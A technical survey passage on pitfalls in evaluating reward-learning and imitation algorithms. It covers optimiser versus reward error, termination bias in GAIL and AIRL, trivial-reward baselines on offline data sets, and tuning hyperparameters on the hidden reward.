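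The hardest problem arises because some algorithms use the optimiser while they are still learning the reward. In preference learning, the current policy supplies the clips that the judge compares. Freire and colleagues describe how this can go wrong when the policy reaches an excellent state for the first time. The predicted reward there is essentially random, and so probably lower than at some familiar, mediocre state. The policy learns to avoid the excellent state, the judge never sees clips of it, and the prediction is never corrected. When they slowed the policy's learning so that it kept trying varied actions for longer, the true return rose modestly on a task that requires a lot of exploration, probably because the judge received more varied clips. In such a case, a weakness of the optimiser causes error in the learned reward, so the algebra still holds but no longer shows which component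 to fix.

Researchers usually evaluate AIRL by scoring the policy trained alongside the reward. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) argue in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* that this can miss rewards that are unable to train a new policy from scratch. Gleave and colleagues found an example in a maze, where AIRL's generator policy did well but a policy retrained on the learned reward failed. Freezing every learned reward and training new policies from scratch with the same optimiser controls for this. The resulting score measures the reward, but no longer the agent that the algorithm originally produced.

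### A run on the hidden reward

A second control is to train the same optimiser on the hidden reward. This run has no reward error, so all its regret is optimiser error. If it does badly, the task is too hard for the optimiser, and low scores for learned rewards are weak evidence against them. Freire and colleagues included this control, using PPO (proximal policy optimisation). It came close to the expert on most tasks, but some runs fell short on a task of sorting four numbers by swapping them.

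It is tempting to treat this run as a ceiling, and to read the distance below it as reward error. The decomposition shows what that assumes:

G(run on hidden reward) − G(run on learned reward) = reward error + optimiser error on the learned reward − optimiser error on the hidden reward

The distance equals the reward error only if the optimiser does equally well on both rewards, and often it does not. Gleave and colleagues trained policies with PPO on several rewards, using nine seeds for each, in a version of the maze with the wall moved. Policies trained on the hidden reward had a mean true return of −6.59, while those trained on a reward learned from preferences did better, at −5.04. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the 95% interval for the hidden reward has an upper end of −5.82. The distance here is −1.55, but reward error cannot be negative, so the optimiser must have lost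 at least 1.55 more return on the hidden reward than on the learned one.

A run on the hidden reward is a useful check on whether the optimiser can handle the task at all. But it does not isolate reward error, and its return is not an upper limit.

### Several seeds

Reinforcement learning results depend heavily on chance, and repeating each run with different random seeds keeps one lucky run from determining the result of a comparison. Freire and colleagues used 15 seeds. This was especially important for preference learning because, on several tasks, some runs matched the expert while others were little better than random. A single run could have suggested either that the method works or that it fails, and few runs scored near the mean.

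Researchers have to vary the seed in the step they want to draw a conclusion about. For the maze experiment, Gleave and colleagues trained five AIRL rewards, kept the one with the highest true return, and then trained policies on it with nine seeds. This averages out luck in training the policy but not in learning the reward, and choosing the best of five biases the result in AIRL's favour. They acknowledge this bias and note that AIRL did worse than the other algorithms anyway.

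Running more seeds does not correct for systematic causes. If the optimiser fails on a reward every time, averaging over a hundred seeds will give a precise estimate of the return, but that return will still reflect the optimiser's failure.

### A grid of rewards and optimisers

The most informative control is a factorial design, in which the researcher trains a policy for every combination of reward and optimiser. Adding a strong optimiser and a run on the hidden reward to the constructed example gives this grid of true returns:

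| Trained on | Weak optimiser | Strong optimiser |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden reward | 65 | 99 |
| X's reward | 60 | 93 |
| Y's reward | 70 | 25 |
| Imitator (no optimiser) | 75 | 75 |

In the left column alone, X looks worst, and Y appears to have improved on the hidden reward. The right column shows that Y's reward has a serious fault. Averaging over the columns would hide this, because Y's mean of 47.5 looks mediocre. If the rewards rank in the same order in every column, the researcher can attribute that order to the rewards with some confidence. Otherwise, any claim that one reward is better has to specify the optimiser.

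Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) ran a real experiment of this kind for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*. They took 107 reward functions that experts had written by hand and trained four standard algorithms (PPO, A2C, DDQN and Q-learning) on each. The agent lives on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. It becomes thirsty at random and can eat only when it is not thirsty. Its true score is the number of steps it spends not hungry. A reward function for this task consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

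The ranking of the rewards depended almost entirely on the algorithm. Booth and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are the same, −1 when one is the reverse of the other and about 0 when they are unrelated. For five of the six pairs of algorithms, τ was between −0.08 and 0.13. For the sixth, PPO and A2C, it was 0.25, which means that they put roughly 62% of pairs of rewards in the same order, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The ranking also depended on the algorithm's settings. In a larger experiment with 5,196 rewards and Q-learning alone, τ between the rankings at learning rates of 0.05 and 0.25 was only 0.11.

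In the most extreme case, one reward scored 232,055 out of a possible 1,000,000 with DDQN and 107 with A2C. Booth and colleagues had picked this reward for its large gap after ten runs with each algorithm, so some of the gap was bound to be luck. They repeated the test with 30 new runs each and reported intervals centred on about 139,000 and 15,000. The gap shrank by almost half but was still large.

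This result is strong evidence of optimiser error because the 107 rewards Booth and colleagues chose all had the right optimal policy, at least in layouts with the food and water in adjacent corners, so in those layouts none had any reward error. For both DDQN and Q-learning, the best reward also differed from the true score, which is further reason not to treat a run on the hidden reward as a ceiling. But the experiment covers a single small task, and people wrote the rewards, so learned rewards might behave differently. The scores also add up performance over all of training, which favours rewards that an algorithm learns from quickly. A benchmark that scores only the final policy might show more agreement.

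A grid can show whether a conclusion depends on the choice of optimiser, which a single shared optimiser cannot, but it still samples only a few optimisers. Slides by Gleave and colleagues list the choice of algorithm, the number of training steps, the batch size, the learning rate and the entropy coefficient among the settings that affect a rollout score. A full grid would have to vary them all, and the computing time grows quickly. Gleave and colleagues needed about 16 minutes to train one policy on a very simple task in which a point moves along a line. Five rewards, four optimisers and nine seeds would take 180 such runs, or about 49 hours one after the other.

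The grid cannot reveal a loophole that all of its optimisers miss. On small tasks, a researcher can avoid this problem by computing the ideal policy directly. Booth and colleagues checked the final rewards of the 30 experts in their study using value iteration, a planning method that computes a near-optimal policy from the known dynamics. This measures reward error with almost no optimiser error, but it is not possible on a task like walking, where the state space is continuous and too large to plan over exactly.

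Even this measurement depended on the layout of the environment. Of the 30 rewards, 25 led to the right behaviour when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners. The experts' rewards were the same in both layouts, and the planner was close to perfect in both. A shared optimiser, a run on the hidden reward, more seeds and a full grid would not have removed this confound, because each varies the training and keeps the environment fixed.

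## How much of the return comes from the environment and the data

On some benchmarks, an agent can earn a high true return without learning anything from human data. In many Atari games, for example, an agent gets stuck or dies unless it takes the actions that lead to winning. Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021), in *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that agents driven purely by curiosity therefore tend to score well in these games, although they never receive the score as a reward. An agent trained on a reward learned from demonstrations might score well for the same reason, even if that reward captured nothing about the game.

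To check directly how much of the return comes from the environment and the data, researchers have replaced the learned reward with a trivial one, such as zero or a constant everywhere, and measured how far the return falls. They found that the return not due to the learned reward came mainly from the rule that ends an episode and from the recorded data on which some agents train.

### What the end of an episode is worth

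Many simulated tasks end an episode early, for example when a walker falls over or a robot reaches its goal. Reinforcement-learning code usually counts no reward after that point, which gives the terminal state a value of zero. This is harmless under the hidden reward, because the designer chose the reward and the ending together. Under a learned reward, the zero is an assumption that doesn't come from the demonstrations. It creates termination bias, in which the agent gains by prolonging the episode if the learned reward is positive everywhere, because every extra step adds to the return, and by ending the episode as soon as it can if the reward is negative everywhere.

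The same reasoning limits what it means to recover a reward "up to a constant", as AIRL does under its assumptions. Adding a constant c to every reward adds

c (1 + γ + … + γᵀ⁻¹) = c (1 − γᵀ) / (1 − γ)

to the return of an episode with T steps. With c = 1 and γ = 0.99, that is about 63 for an episode of 100 steps and 100 for one of 1,000. If all episodes have the same length, every policy gains the same amount and the ranking stays as it was. Otherwise the constant is itself a preference for long episodes, or for short ones if c is negative.

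In GAIL, the sign of the learned reward depends on which formula the researcher chooses. Let D be the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a state-action pair came from the expert. Some implementations train the policy on −log(1 − D), which is never negative, and others on log D, which is never positive. Both increase with D, so both favour behaviour that resembles the expert's. But Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, observe that the positive form has worked well on tasks whose hidden reward includes a survival bonus, and that people often use the negative form on tasks with a penalty for each step. A researcher who picks the form that suits the task has given the algorithm information about the hidden reward that it did not learn from the demonstrations.

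### A loop that pays better than the goal

Kostrikov and colleagues show the problem with three states: a start, a middle state and a goal that ends the episode. The expert goes from the start to the middle and then to the goal. A looping policy goes back to the start once before finishing, so it makes four moves instead of two. The best possible discriminator outputs the expert's share of a move divided by the sum of the two policies' shares, which gives these rewards under the positive formula (in natural logarithms):

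| Move | Share of expert's moves | Share of looper's moves | D | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start to middle | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.69 |
| Middle to start | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle to goal | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 1.10 |

With γ = 0.99, the returns are

expert: 0.69 + 0.99 × 1.10 ≈ 1.78

looper: 0.69 + 0 + 0.98 × 0.69 + 0.97 × 1.10 ≈ 2.44

The discriminator classifies the backward move perfectly, but the lowest reward it can assign is zero, and the detour lets the agent collect the reward for moving from the start to the middle twice. The expert's route would earn a higher return than the detour only if that reward were less than (1 − γ²)/γ, or about 2%, of the reward for reaching the goal, but here it is 63%.

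These numbers show that the training signal can favour a worse policy over the expert's. They don't prove that the policy would loop forever, because GAIL keeps retraining its discriminator. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) extends the argument to expert routes of any length. It assumes a discriminator that gives a fixed reward for each expert action and nothing for any other. Under that assumption, hovering just short of the goal earns a higher discounted return than reaching it whenever γ is above about 0.62, and 0.99 is a standard choice.

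### A constant reward on Hopper

On other tasks, the same bias produces good scores. Hopper is a simulated one-legged figure whose episode ends if it falls. Its hidden reward has the same parts as the walker's, including the bonus of 1 for each step it stays up. Kostrikov and colleagues trained a policy on this task with an untrained GAIL discriminator that output 0.5 for every state and action. The reward was therefore log 2, about 0.69, on every step, and the policy used no demonstrations.

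The policy reached a true return of around 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's. Episodes last at most 1,000 steps, so a hopper that stood upright the whole time would earn about that much from the survival bonus alone. The policy also did better than behavioural cloning, which had four demonstrations. This is weaker evidence against cloning than it seems, because Kostrikov and colleagues kept only every twentieth step of the demonstrations to make imitation harder, and they note that cloning is competitive with GAIL on complete demonstrations.

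The usual normalised scale doesn't show this head start, because it sets zero at the return of a random policy, which is close to nothing on Hopper. Suppose the expert's return is 3,000 and an imitator's is 2,000. The imitator's normalised score is about 0.67, but it has covered only half the distance from the 1,000 reached with a constant reward to the expert's return.

### Two tasks that expose the bias

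Freire and colleagues built two diagnostic tasks, EarlyTerm+ and EarlyTerm−, to detect termination bias. Both have the same three states. The agent moves back and forth between two of them, and from one it can also enter the third, which ends the episode. Otherwise, the episode ends after ten steps. In EarlyTerm+ every reward is +1, so the best policy keeps moving back and forth. In EarlyTerm− every reward is −1, so the best policy ends the episode at the first opportunity. An algorithm that learns from the expert's demonstrations should pass both tasks, while one with a fixed bias toward ending or prolonging episodes will pass one and fail the other.

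Freire and colleagues ran three public implementations of GAIL, with 15 seeds each. Two of them, from the libraries *imitation* and *Stable Baselines*, matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ but did worse than random on EarlyTerm−. The third, from the code that Fu published with AIRL, succeeded on EarlyTerm− but did worse than random on EarlyTerm+. A benchmark of tasks like Hopper would therefore probably favour the first two implementations, while races to a goal would probably favour the third.

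Preference learning failed in a different way, and its results on both tasks ranged from random to expert level. The implementation compared clips of equal length, which all have the same total reward on these tasks. The comparisons therefore contained no information, and the reward network kept its random starting values. In some runs those values happened to lead to the right behaviour.

### Attempts to remove the bias from the algorithm

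To fix this, Kostrikov and colleagues proposed treating the end of an episode as an extra state that lasts forever. They mark this state with its own input and include it in the data the discriminator receives from both the expert and the policy. The algorithm can then learn from the demonstrations whether ending the episode is good. They tested this with human demonstrations on two tasks, in which a simulated robot arm reaches for or pushes a block. The positive GAIL reward failed completely with 600 demonstrations, while their algorithm quickly learned to imitate.

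Jena and colleagues found a weakness in the repair when an episode can end in more than one way. They used five small grid tasks. In Empty, the episode ends only at the goal, and in DoorKey the agent must first fetch a key and unlock a door. In GoToDoor, opening any of four doors ends the episode, but only the red one counts as success. In RedBlueDoors, the agent should open the red door and then the blue one, but opening the blue door ends the episode even if the red one is still closed. In DistShift, reaching either lava or the goal ends the episode. They trained the learned rewards with 1,000 expert episodes, and the table gives the percentage of successful episodes over three seeds.

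| Reward for the policy | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive constant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Learned, never negative | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Negative constant | 100 | 25 | 38 | 0 | 65 |
| Learned, never positive | 100 | 100 | 93 | 83 | 85 |
| Learned, with a reward for the end state | 100 | 83 | 26 | 70 | 76 |
| Learned, either sign | 100 | 100 | 97 | 91 | 97 |

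The result for the negative constant mirrors the Hopper result. Policies trained on it solve Empty every time, so a perfect score there is no evidence that an algorithm has learned from its demonstrations. They never solve RedBlueDoors, so much of the 83% for the learned negative reward must come from the expert's data. The score can also mislead in the opposite way. The policies in the second row had the same demonstrations but almost never succeeded, because reaching the goal would have ended their positive rewards. From the score alone, a researcher would conclude, perhaps wrongly, that the discriminator had learned nothing.

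The repair succeeds only 26% of the time on GoToDoor, about as often as opening a door at random. All episodes end in the same extra state, so rewarding the policy for ending the episode as the expert did also rewards it for opening the wrong door.

AIRL's reward, log D − log(1 − D), which can be positive or negative, did best or tied for best on all five grids. But Kostrikov and colleagues report that it has its own bias on tasks that reward survival. Early in training, the discriminator can easily tell an unskilled policy from the expert, so most rewards are negative and the agent learns to end the episode. None of these formulas has proved free of bias on every kind of task, so benchmark designers have to guard against it.

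### Trivial rewards on recorded data

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed recording of transitions, without further access to the environment. Here, the rollout method means labelling the recording with the learned reward and training a policy on it. A high return can also come from the recording itself. If it contains only expert behaviour, a policy that stays close to it will do well whatever the reward labels are.

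Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, measured how much the labels matter on 17 data sets from the D4RL collection. They trained policies with the true rewards, with every reward replaced by the data set's average, and with every reward set to zero. They ran four offline algorithms and gave detailed results for one, advantage-weighted regression (AWR), averaged over three seeds. Some of the true returns were:

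| Data set | True reward | Average everywhere | Zero everywhere | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper-medium | 1,152.1 | 1,192.8 | 963.6 | 18.3 |
| Hopper-expert | 571.7 | 617.2 | 427.6 | 18.3 |
| Half Cheetah-medium | 4,096.0 | 3,984.4 | 3,898.3 | −285.8 |
| Maze2D-medium | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 | 44.8 |

For Hopper and Half Cheetah, "medium" means that the data come from a policy of middling skill. In Maze2D, it refers to the maze. The Maze2D data show a ball travelling between randomly chosen points, while the hidden reward depends on the ball's distance from one fixed target. Copying these data does not steer the ball toward that target, so the return depends heavily on the labels.

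To decide which data sets can test a reward-learning algorithm, Shin and colleagues computed a degradation percentage. It compares the true reward's return with those of the three alternatives (average, zero and random policy):

degradation = max(true − best alternative, 0) / (true − worst alternative) × 100%

For Maze2D-medium, the degradation is (134.6 − 44.8) / (134.6 − 30.5) = 89.8 / 104.1, or 86.3%. For Hopper-medium, it is zero because the best alternative gives a higher return than the true reward. Shin and colleagues kept the five data sets with a degradation of at least 20%.

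AWR's update rule explains much of the pattern. AWR is behavioural cloning with each recorded action weighted by exp((R − V)/β), where R is the return that followed the action, V is the return expected from that state and β is a constant. If all rewards are zero, every weight is 1 and AWR becomes plain cloning. The same happens with a constant positive reward if all episodes have the same length, at least in deterministic tasks. If some episodes end early, the longer ones receive more weight, so episode length again gives the learner information about the task. This would explain why the constant reward beat zero reward by 229 on Hopper, where a fall ends the episode, but by only 86 on Half Cheetah, where all episodes have the same length and returns are several times larger.

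AWR seems to have been a weak optimiser in these runs. With the true reward, its return on Hopper was half as high from expert data as from medium data, and on Half Cheetah it was 468 from expert data and 4,096 from medium data. If AWR can't learn a good policy from correct rewards and expert behaviour, its returns may not show how much correct rewards help. The constant reward's return on Hopper-medium was 41 points higher than the true reward's, but with only three seeds, that difference is too small to show that the constant reward is better.

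The kitchen tasks, in which a robot arm operates a kettle, a microwave and other objects, are harder still to interpret. Kitchen-complete qualified with a listed degradation of 25.0%, but the printed returns are 0.3 for both the true reward and a zero reward, which would give no degradation. Rounding could explain that discrepancy, but not the 16.7% listed for Kitchen-mixed, where the constant reward earned 0.5 and the true reward 0.3, because the formula gives zero for any values that round to these.

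The main finding doesn't depend on those rows, and the study's own preference-learning results show why it matters. Shin and colleagues trained rewards on a small number of comparisons, with the hidden reward as the judge, and reported scores on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and a policy trained on the true reward gets 100. The trivial rewards can be put on the same scale:

| Labels | Hopper-medium | Maze2D-medium |
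|---|---|---|
| True reward | 100 | 100 |
| Reward learned from comparisons | 94 | 86 |
| Average everywhere | 104 | −16 |
| Zero everywhere | 83 | −11 |

The learned reward's score of 94 on Hopper is no evidence of learning, since a constant reward does at least as well. Its score of 86 on the maze is good evidence, because policies trained on either trivial reward did worse than random there. Without the last two rows, which show the trivial rewards, the learned reward would look slightly more successful on Hopper than on the maze.

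### Why a reversed reward can still work

Similarity to cloning explains why trivial rewards can match the policy that recorded the data. It doesn't explain why they sometimes do much better. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained about 16,000 agents with five offline algorithms. They used zero rewards, random numbers between 0 and 1, and the true rewards with their signs reversed. These are normalised scores for one of the algorithms, ATAC, averaged over ten seeds, with the reference expert at 100:

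| Data set | Cloning | True | Zero | Random | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper-medium | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper-medium-replay | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Half Cheetah-medium | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
| Half Cheetah-medium-expert | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
| Half Cheetah-expert | 92.9 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |

On Hopper-medium, an agent trained to avoid moving forward moved forward better than one trained on the true reward. Li and colleagues attribute this to pessimism in the algorithm combined with bias in the data.

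Offline reinforcement learning algorithms take a standard precaution called pessimism: they assume that actions missing from the recorded data have bad consequences, because the agent can't try them. Pessimism gives the agent a long-run incentive to stay in situations that the data cover, which Li and colleagues call a survival instinct. The Hopper recordings stop when the hopper falls. When Li and colleagues trained on wrong rewards, they also deleted the final transitions that show the fall, so falling takes the agent outside the situations that the data cover.

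A numerical example shows how this can overcome a reversed reward. Suppose that hopping forward has a true reward of 3 per step, so its reversed reward is −3, the worst in the data. With γ = 0.99, hopping forever is worth −3 / 0.01 = −300. If falling over ended the episode at a value of zero, an ordinary agent would fall over immediately. But in their ATAC runs, Li and colleagues set the lowest possible value estimate at twice the value of receiving the worst reward forever, which is −600 here. If the algorithm assigns a value close to −600 to situations outside the data, the agent does better to keep hopping.

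The data determine whether survival is useful. Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves the problem of maximising whatever reward it receives while staying within the data. If every policy that stays within the data has a high true return, the reward labels hardly matter. Expert recordings meet this condition, and recordings of poor policies can too, provided that the longer episodes are also the better ones. In Hopper-medium, an episode's score is almost proportional to its length.

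The other rows of the table fit this account. The replay data for Hopper come from many different policies, so there are many ways to survive, and the wrong rewards lowered the score by 24 to 53 points. In Half Cheetah, where all episodes have the same length, the wrong rewards mostly did no better than cloning, and they did worse on the mixed medium-expert data. On the expert data, any labels were good enough.

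Li and colleagues use this to measure a data set's bias. They divide the best attainable return by the gap between that return and the worst return obtained with a wrong reward. If the best attainable score is 100, Hopper-medium has a bias of 100 / (100 − 91.5), or about 12, and Half Cheetah-medium-expert has a bias of 100 / (100 − 41.0), or about 1.7. The measure depends on the algorithm as well as the data set, because a less pessimistic algorithm may not exploit the same bias.

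One apparent exception, an algorithm called CQL on medium data for the walker, was due to deleting the falls from the data rather than to changing the reward. CQL scored 81.4 with the true reward and 2.0 with zero reward, but Li and colleagues had deleted the falls only for the wrong rewards. When they also deleted them for the true reward, CQL scored 2.1. The same deletion left ATAC's true-reward score on Hopper-medium almost unchanged, at 88.1.

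Li and colleagues chose the degree of pessimism separately for each data set and each kind of reward, based on the true return in trial runs. Their results therefore show what a trivial reward can achieve when the hidden true reward is used for tuning. In one case, policies trained with random reward labels scored 101.1 in the trial runs and 58.8 on fresh seeds.

### Baselines, fixed lengths and competing goals

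Li and colleagues recommend training offline algorithms on wrong rewards as well as the true one, and the same control makes sense for reward learning. The researcher reruns the whole pipeline with trivial rewards, using the same optimiser and the same amount of tuning, and compares the learned reward with the best trivial one. The trivial rewards should include constants of both signs, since on Empty one sign solved the task every time and the other never did. The true reward must also clearly beat the trivial ones. If it doesn't, as with AWR on Hopper-medium, that combination of task and optimiser can't show that any learned reward is good.

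Fixed-length episodes prevent the leak through termination, because a constant reward per step then adds the same amount to every policy's return. Gleave, Taufeeque and colleagues used them for the walker results in the first section. Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks, uses them by default, with 500 steps whether or not the robot succeeds. Li and colleagues had to make success end the episode to give these tasks the bias they wanted to study, and they note that the original version generally lacks it. With fixed-length episodes, a fallen walker has to stay in the simulation, and the scores no longer match those published for the standard task. Fixed-length episodes also don't correct for the quality of the data, as the expert recordings for Half Cheetah show.

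Fixed episode lengths also don't help when the environment rewards only one kind of behaviour, as in the Atari games. For such cases, Shah and colleagues recommend open worlds with many possible goals, and they chose Minecraft. Shin and colleagues applied the idea on a small scale with a pole hinged to a cart. They recorded 1,000 episodes of random actions, each exactly 200 steps long, and used preferences to teach three different behaviours from the same recording. Two of these were spinning the pole clockwise and counter-clockwise.

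| Steps out of 200 with the cart in view | Clockwise | Counter-clockwise |
|---|---|---|
| Random recording | 71 | 72 |
| Policy taught that direction | 128 | 190 |

A pole can't spin both ways at once, so any policy that ignores the preferences can score at most 200 steps in total across the two columns. The two taught policies total 319. Bias in the environment, the data or the optimiser could not produce that total alone, so at least 119 of those steps depend on what the algorithm learned from the preferences. This is stronger evidence than a trivial-reward baseline, because it rules out every reward that is the same for both goals, not just those tested.

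A high score on such a task shows that the agent learned something about the goal from the human data that it couldn't have got elsewhere, but it doesn't show that the learned reward is accurate. The two spinning tasks should be equally hard, and the recording favours neither direction, yet one policy spun the right way for 62 more steps than the other. That gap could come from the reward or from the optimiser.

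## Tuning on the hidden reward, and judging agents without one

In the hidden-reward test, the algorithm never receives the reward, but the researcher usually uses it to choose the algorithm's settings. Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning*, call this a major flaw in how the field evaluates imitation. Anyone with a reward function can train on it directly, so the people who need imitation are those without one. They can't tune this way and may never reach the published score.

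### How the reward reaches the policy

Suppose a researcher has 20 demonstrations and an adversarial imitation algorithm. She trains it at several learning rates, scores each policy on the hidden reward and keeps the best rate. She saves the policy at ten points during training and keeps the snapshot with the highest return. She tries GAIL's positive and negative reward formulas and keeps the one that gives the higher return. Finally, she leaves out each demonstration in turn and drops those whose absence raises the return. The algorithm never receives the hidden reward, but the final policy still depends on it through four choices that a user couldn't make on a new task without a reward function.

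Tuning on the hidden reward reveals little information about it. A choice among 25 configurations carries at most log₂ 25 ≈ 4.6 bits, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning receives a reward at every step. But even one bit can be enough to solve a task without any demonstrations, as on the Empty grid in the previous section, where a researcher can try a constant positive reward and a constant negative one and keep whichever works better.

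The practice continued in *A Comparison of Imitation Learning Algorithms for Bimanual Manipulation* (2024), which searches automatically over settings for a set of two-armed robot tasks. The search evaluates each configuration ten times during training, averaging each evaluation over ten episodes, and tries to maximize the highest of the ten averages. The environment's reward therefore determines both which settings are chosen and which point in training counts.

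### The best of several noisy runs

Picking the best run inflates a score in two ways, by selecting a better configuration and by selecting a lucky run. Suppose the average scores of a method's possible configurations follow a bell curve with mean 0.70 and standard deviation 0.10, and a single run differs from its configuration's average by random noise with the same standard deviation. Single-run scores then have a standard deviation of √(0.10² + 0.10²), or 0.141. The highest of N such scores is on average c standard deviations above the mean, where c is 1.03 for N = 4, 1.97 for N = 25 and 2.51 for N = 100. On average, half of that excess comes from luck, because noise accounts for half of the variance.

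| Configurations tried | Best score in the search | Same settings, fresh seeds | Settings picked at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| 25 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 1.05 | 0.88 | 0.70 |

Rerunning the chosen settings with fresh seeds removes the part of the gain that is due to luck. Li and colleagues saw a fall from 101.1 to 58.8 when they did this, which shows how large that part can be. The rest of the gain, 0.14 for 25 configurations, remains after any number of reruns because the chosen settings really are better, but a user who has no reward to choose them with cannot obtain it.

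This second part also distorts comparisons between methods. Suppose a rival method averages 0.80 in every configuration. After a search over 25 configurations and a rerun on fresh seeds, the first method scores 0.84 and the rival 0.80. Without the reward to tune on, the first scores 0.70 and the rival still scores 0.80. Methods with more settings tend to gain more from tuning because there is more to search and usually a wider spread of results.

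One remedy is to give every method the same tuning budget. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) does this by estimating how well each method's best model would do after a fixed number of random trials. This stops researchers from tuning their own method more than the baselines. But it would not have changed the ranking in the example, because both methods already had 25 trials.

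### Choosing settings without the reward

Hussenot and colleagues wanted to know how much of the return survives when the researcher can't consult the reward. They used behavioural cloning, a GAIL-style adversarial method, and PWIL, which rewards a policy for keeping its states and actions close to the expert's. The nine tasks were five simulated walkers and runners and four tasks for a simulated five-fingered hand, known as Adroit. For each method and task they trained 500 agents, from 100 random configurations under each of five seeds, which makes 13,500 in all. They then simulated 100 practitioners. Each practitioner drew 25 of the 100 configurations and picked a policy using one of these guides:

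- the true return, for comparison
- the average squared difference between the policy's actions and the expert's, in states from the demonstrations
- state divergence, which measures how far the states that the policy visits would have to move to match those in the demonstrations
- a neural network's estimate of whether the visited states resemble the expert's
- the return under the algorithm's own learned reward

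When the true return was used to choose both settings and snapshots, all three methods matched or beat the expert on almost every task, and cloning clearly beat it on a pen-turning task. Hussenot and colleagues regard this as an artefact of selection, since all three methods only try to copy the expert. That is plausible, and the last row of the constructed table shows the same effect. But an imitator can also beat an imperfect expert by averaging out the expert's random mistakes, so selection may not be the whole explanation.

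State divergence was the best of the reward-free guides. When the simulated practitioners used it to choose both the method and its settings, they got returns similar to the expert's on both groups of tasks. But on the Adroit tasks, each individual method did much worse when tuned with any reward-free guide than with the true return. A user who can switch methods may therefore lose little return by tuning without the reward. But a benchmark table that reports each method tuned on the true return can greatly overstate how well that method would do without it.

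The learned reward was a poor guide, usually worse than comparing actions. For the adversarial method, Hussenot and colleagues attribute this to the discriminator, which keeps changing, so reward totals from different runs or stages of training aren't on the same scale.

A reward-free guide can also favour a particular method. Choosing by action error gave about the same results as always using cloning, even where cloning wasn't the best method, probably because cloning is trained to minimise that error. State divergence is close to what PWIL minimises and could in principle favour it, but in these experiments choosing by state divergence led to methods about as good as the best one. State divergence also requires a sensible distance between states, which is easy to define for joint angles but takes extra work for camera images.

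Researchers can also tune settings on tasks that have a reward and reuse them on a task that lacks one. When Hussenot and colleagues tried this, it worked better the more tasks they tuned on, but even tuning on all the other tasks in the group did worse than using state divergence to tune on the task itself. The settings for behavioral cloning carried over best.

### Synthetic experts and human ones

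Carrying settings over is riskier when the demonstrator changes. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021), by many of the same researchers, reports which choices mattered across more than 500,000 trained adversarial imitation agents. The first search varied 57 settings at random, and the main search varied 43. For each option, the paper gives the 95th percentile of scores across all configurations that included it, which is roughly what the best of 13 random configurations would reach. The scores thus include a fixed amount of tuning on the hidden reward.

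Minor settings often had large effects. In many cases, rescaling the neural networks' inputs changed results more than the choice of reward formula or reinforcement-learning algorithm did, and it could help or hurt depending on the task. An earlier study that used a single configuration had concluded that good results required a gradient penalty, which keeps the discriminator from changing too sharply. Orsini and colleagues got excellent results on the same tasks without any such constraint after tuning the other settings.

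Most benchmarks use synthetic demonstrations, produced by a trained agent, because people's time is expensive. Orsini and colleagues compared synthetic and human demonstrations on two Adroit tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail, and found that the best settings differed. AIRL's reward formula did best with synthetic demonstrations, and GAIL's positive formula did best with human ones. Showing the discriminator the expert's actions as well as the states helped on most tasks with synthetic demonstrations but hurt with human ones.

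They suggest that this is because the people could stop when they thought they had finished, whereas the agent had to act for exactly 200 steps. The agent therefore can't match the human distribution of states exactly. The AIRL formula corresponds to a divergence that can grow without limit when the agent visits a state that the expert never visits. The divergence behind GAIL's formula can't exceed ln 2, about 0.69, so an unavoidable mismatch does less harm.

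Orsini and colleagues acknowledge that two tasks are too few to establish a general rule. Still, a researcher who tuned on synthetic door demonstrations and then switched to human ones would have kept using the wrong formula, and without a reward would have had no score with which to detect the mistake. The hidden reward also fits human data less well. On the door task it is highest when the door is fully open, and some people may have stopped slightly before that. Orsini and colleagues nevertheless consider it a reasonable measure.

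### Later reward-free selection

*Expert Proximity as Surrogate Rewards for Single Demonstration Imitation Learning* (Chiang, Lan and colleagues, 2024) partly solves the problem of the changing discriminator. Its method, which learns from one demonstration, trains a network to predict whether one state can follow another in a single step, and rewards the agent for reaching states from which it could step back onto the expert's path. The scale of this reward drifts as the network improves during training. On Hopper, Ant and the walker, the agent's total surrogate reward rose and then fell over three million steps, but its true return did not follow that pattern.

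To correct for the drift, Chiang and colleagues divide the agent's total by the expert demonstration's total under the same version of the reward. The ratio rose and fell with the true return on all five of their simulated walking and running tasks. This supports using the ratio to choose a snapshot from a training run, which they call blind model selection. It is weaker evidence for using the ratio to choose between settings, and no evidence for using it to compare methods with different learned rewards. In their main comparison with five other methods, they still pick snapshots by the true return, so the scores don't show how well blind selection would do.

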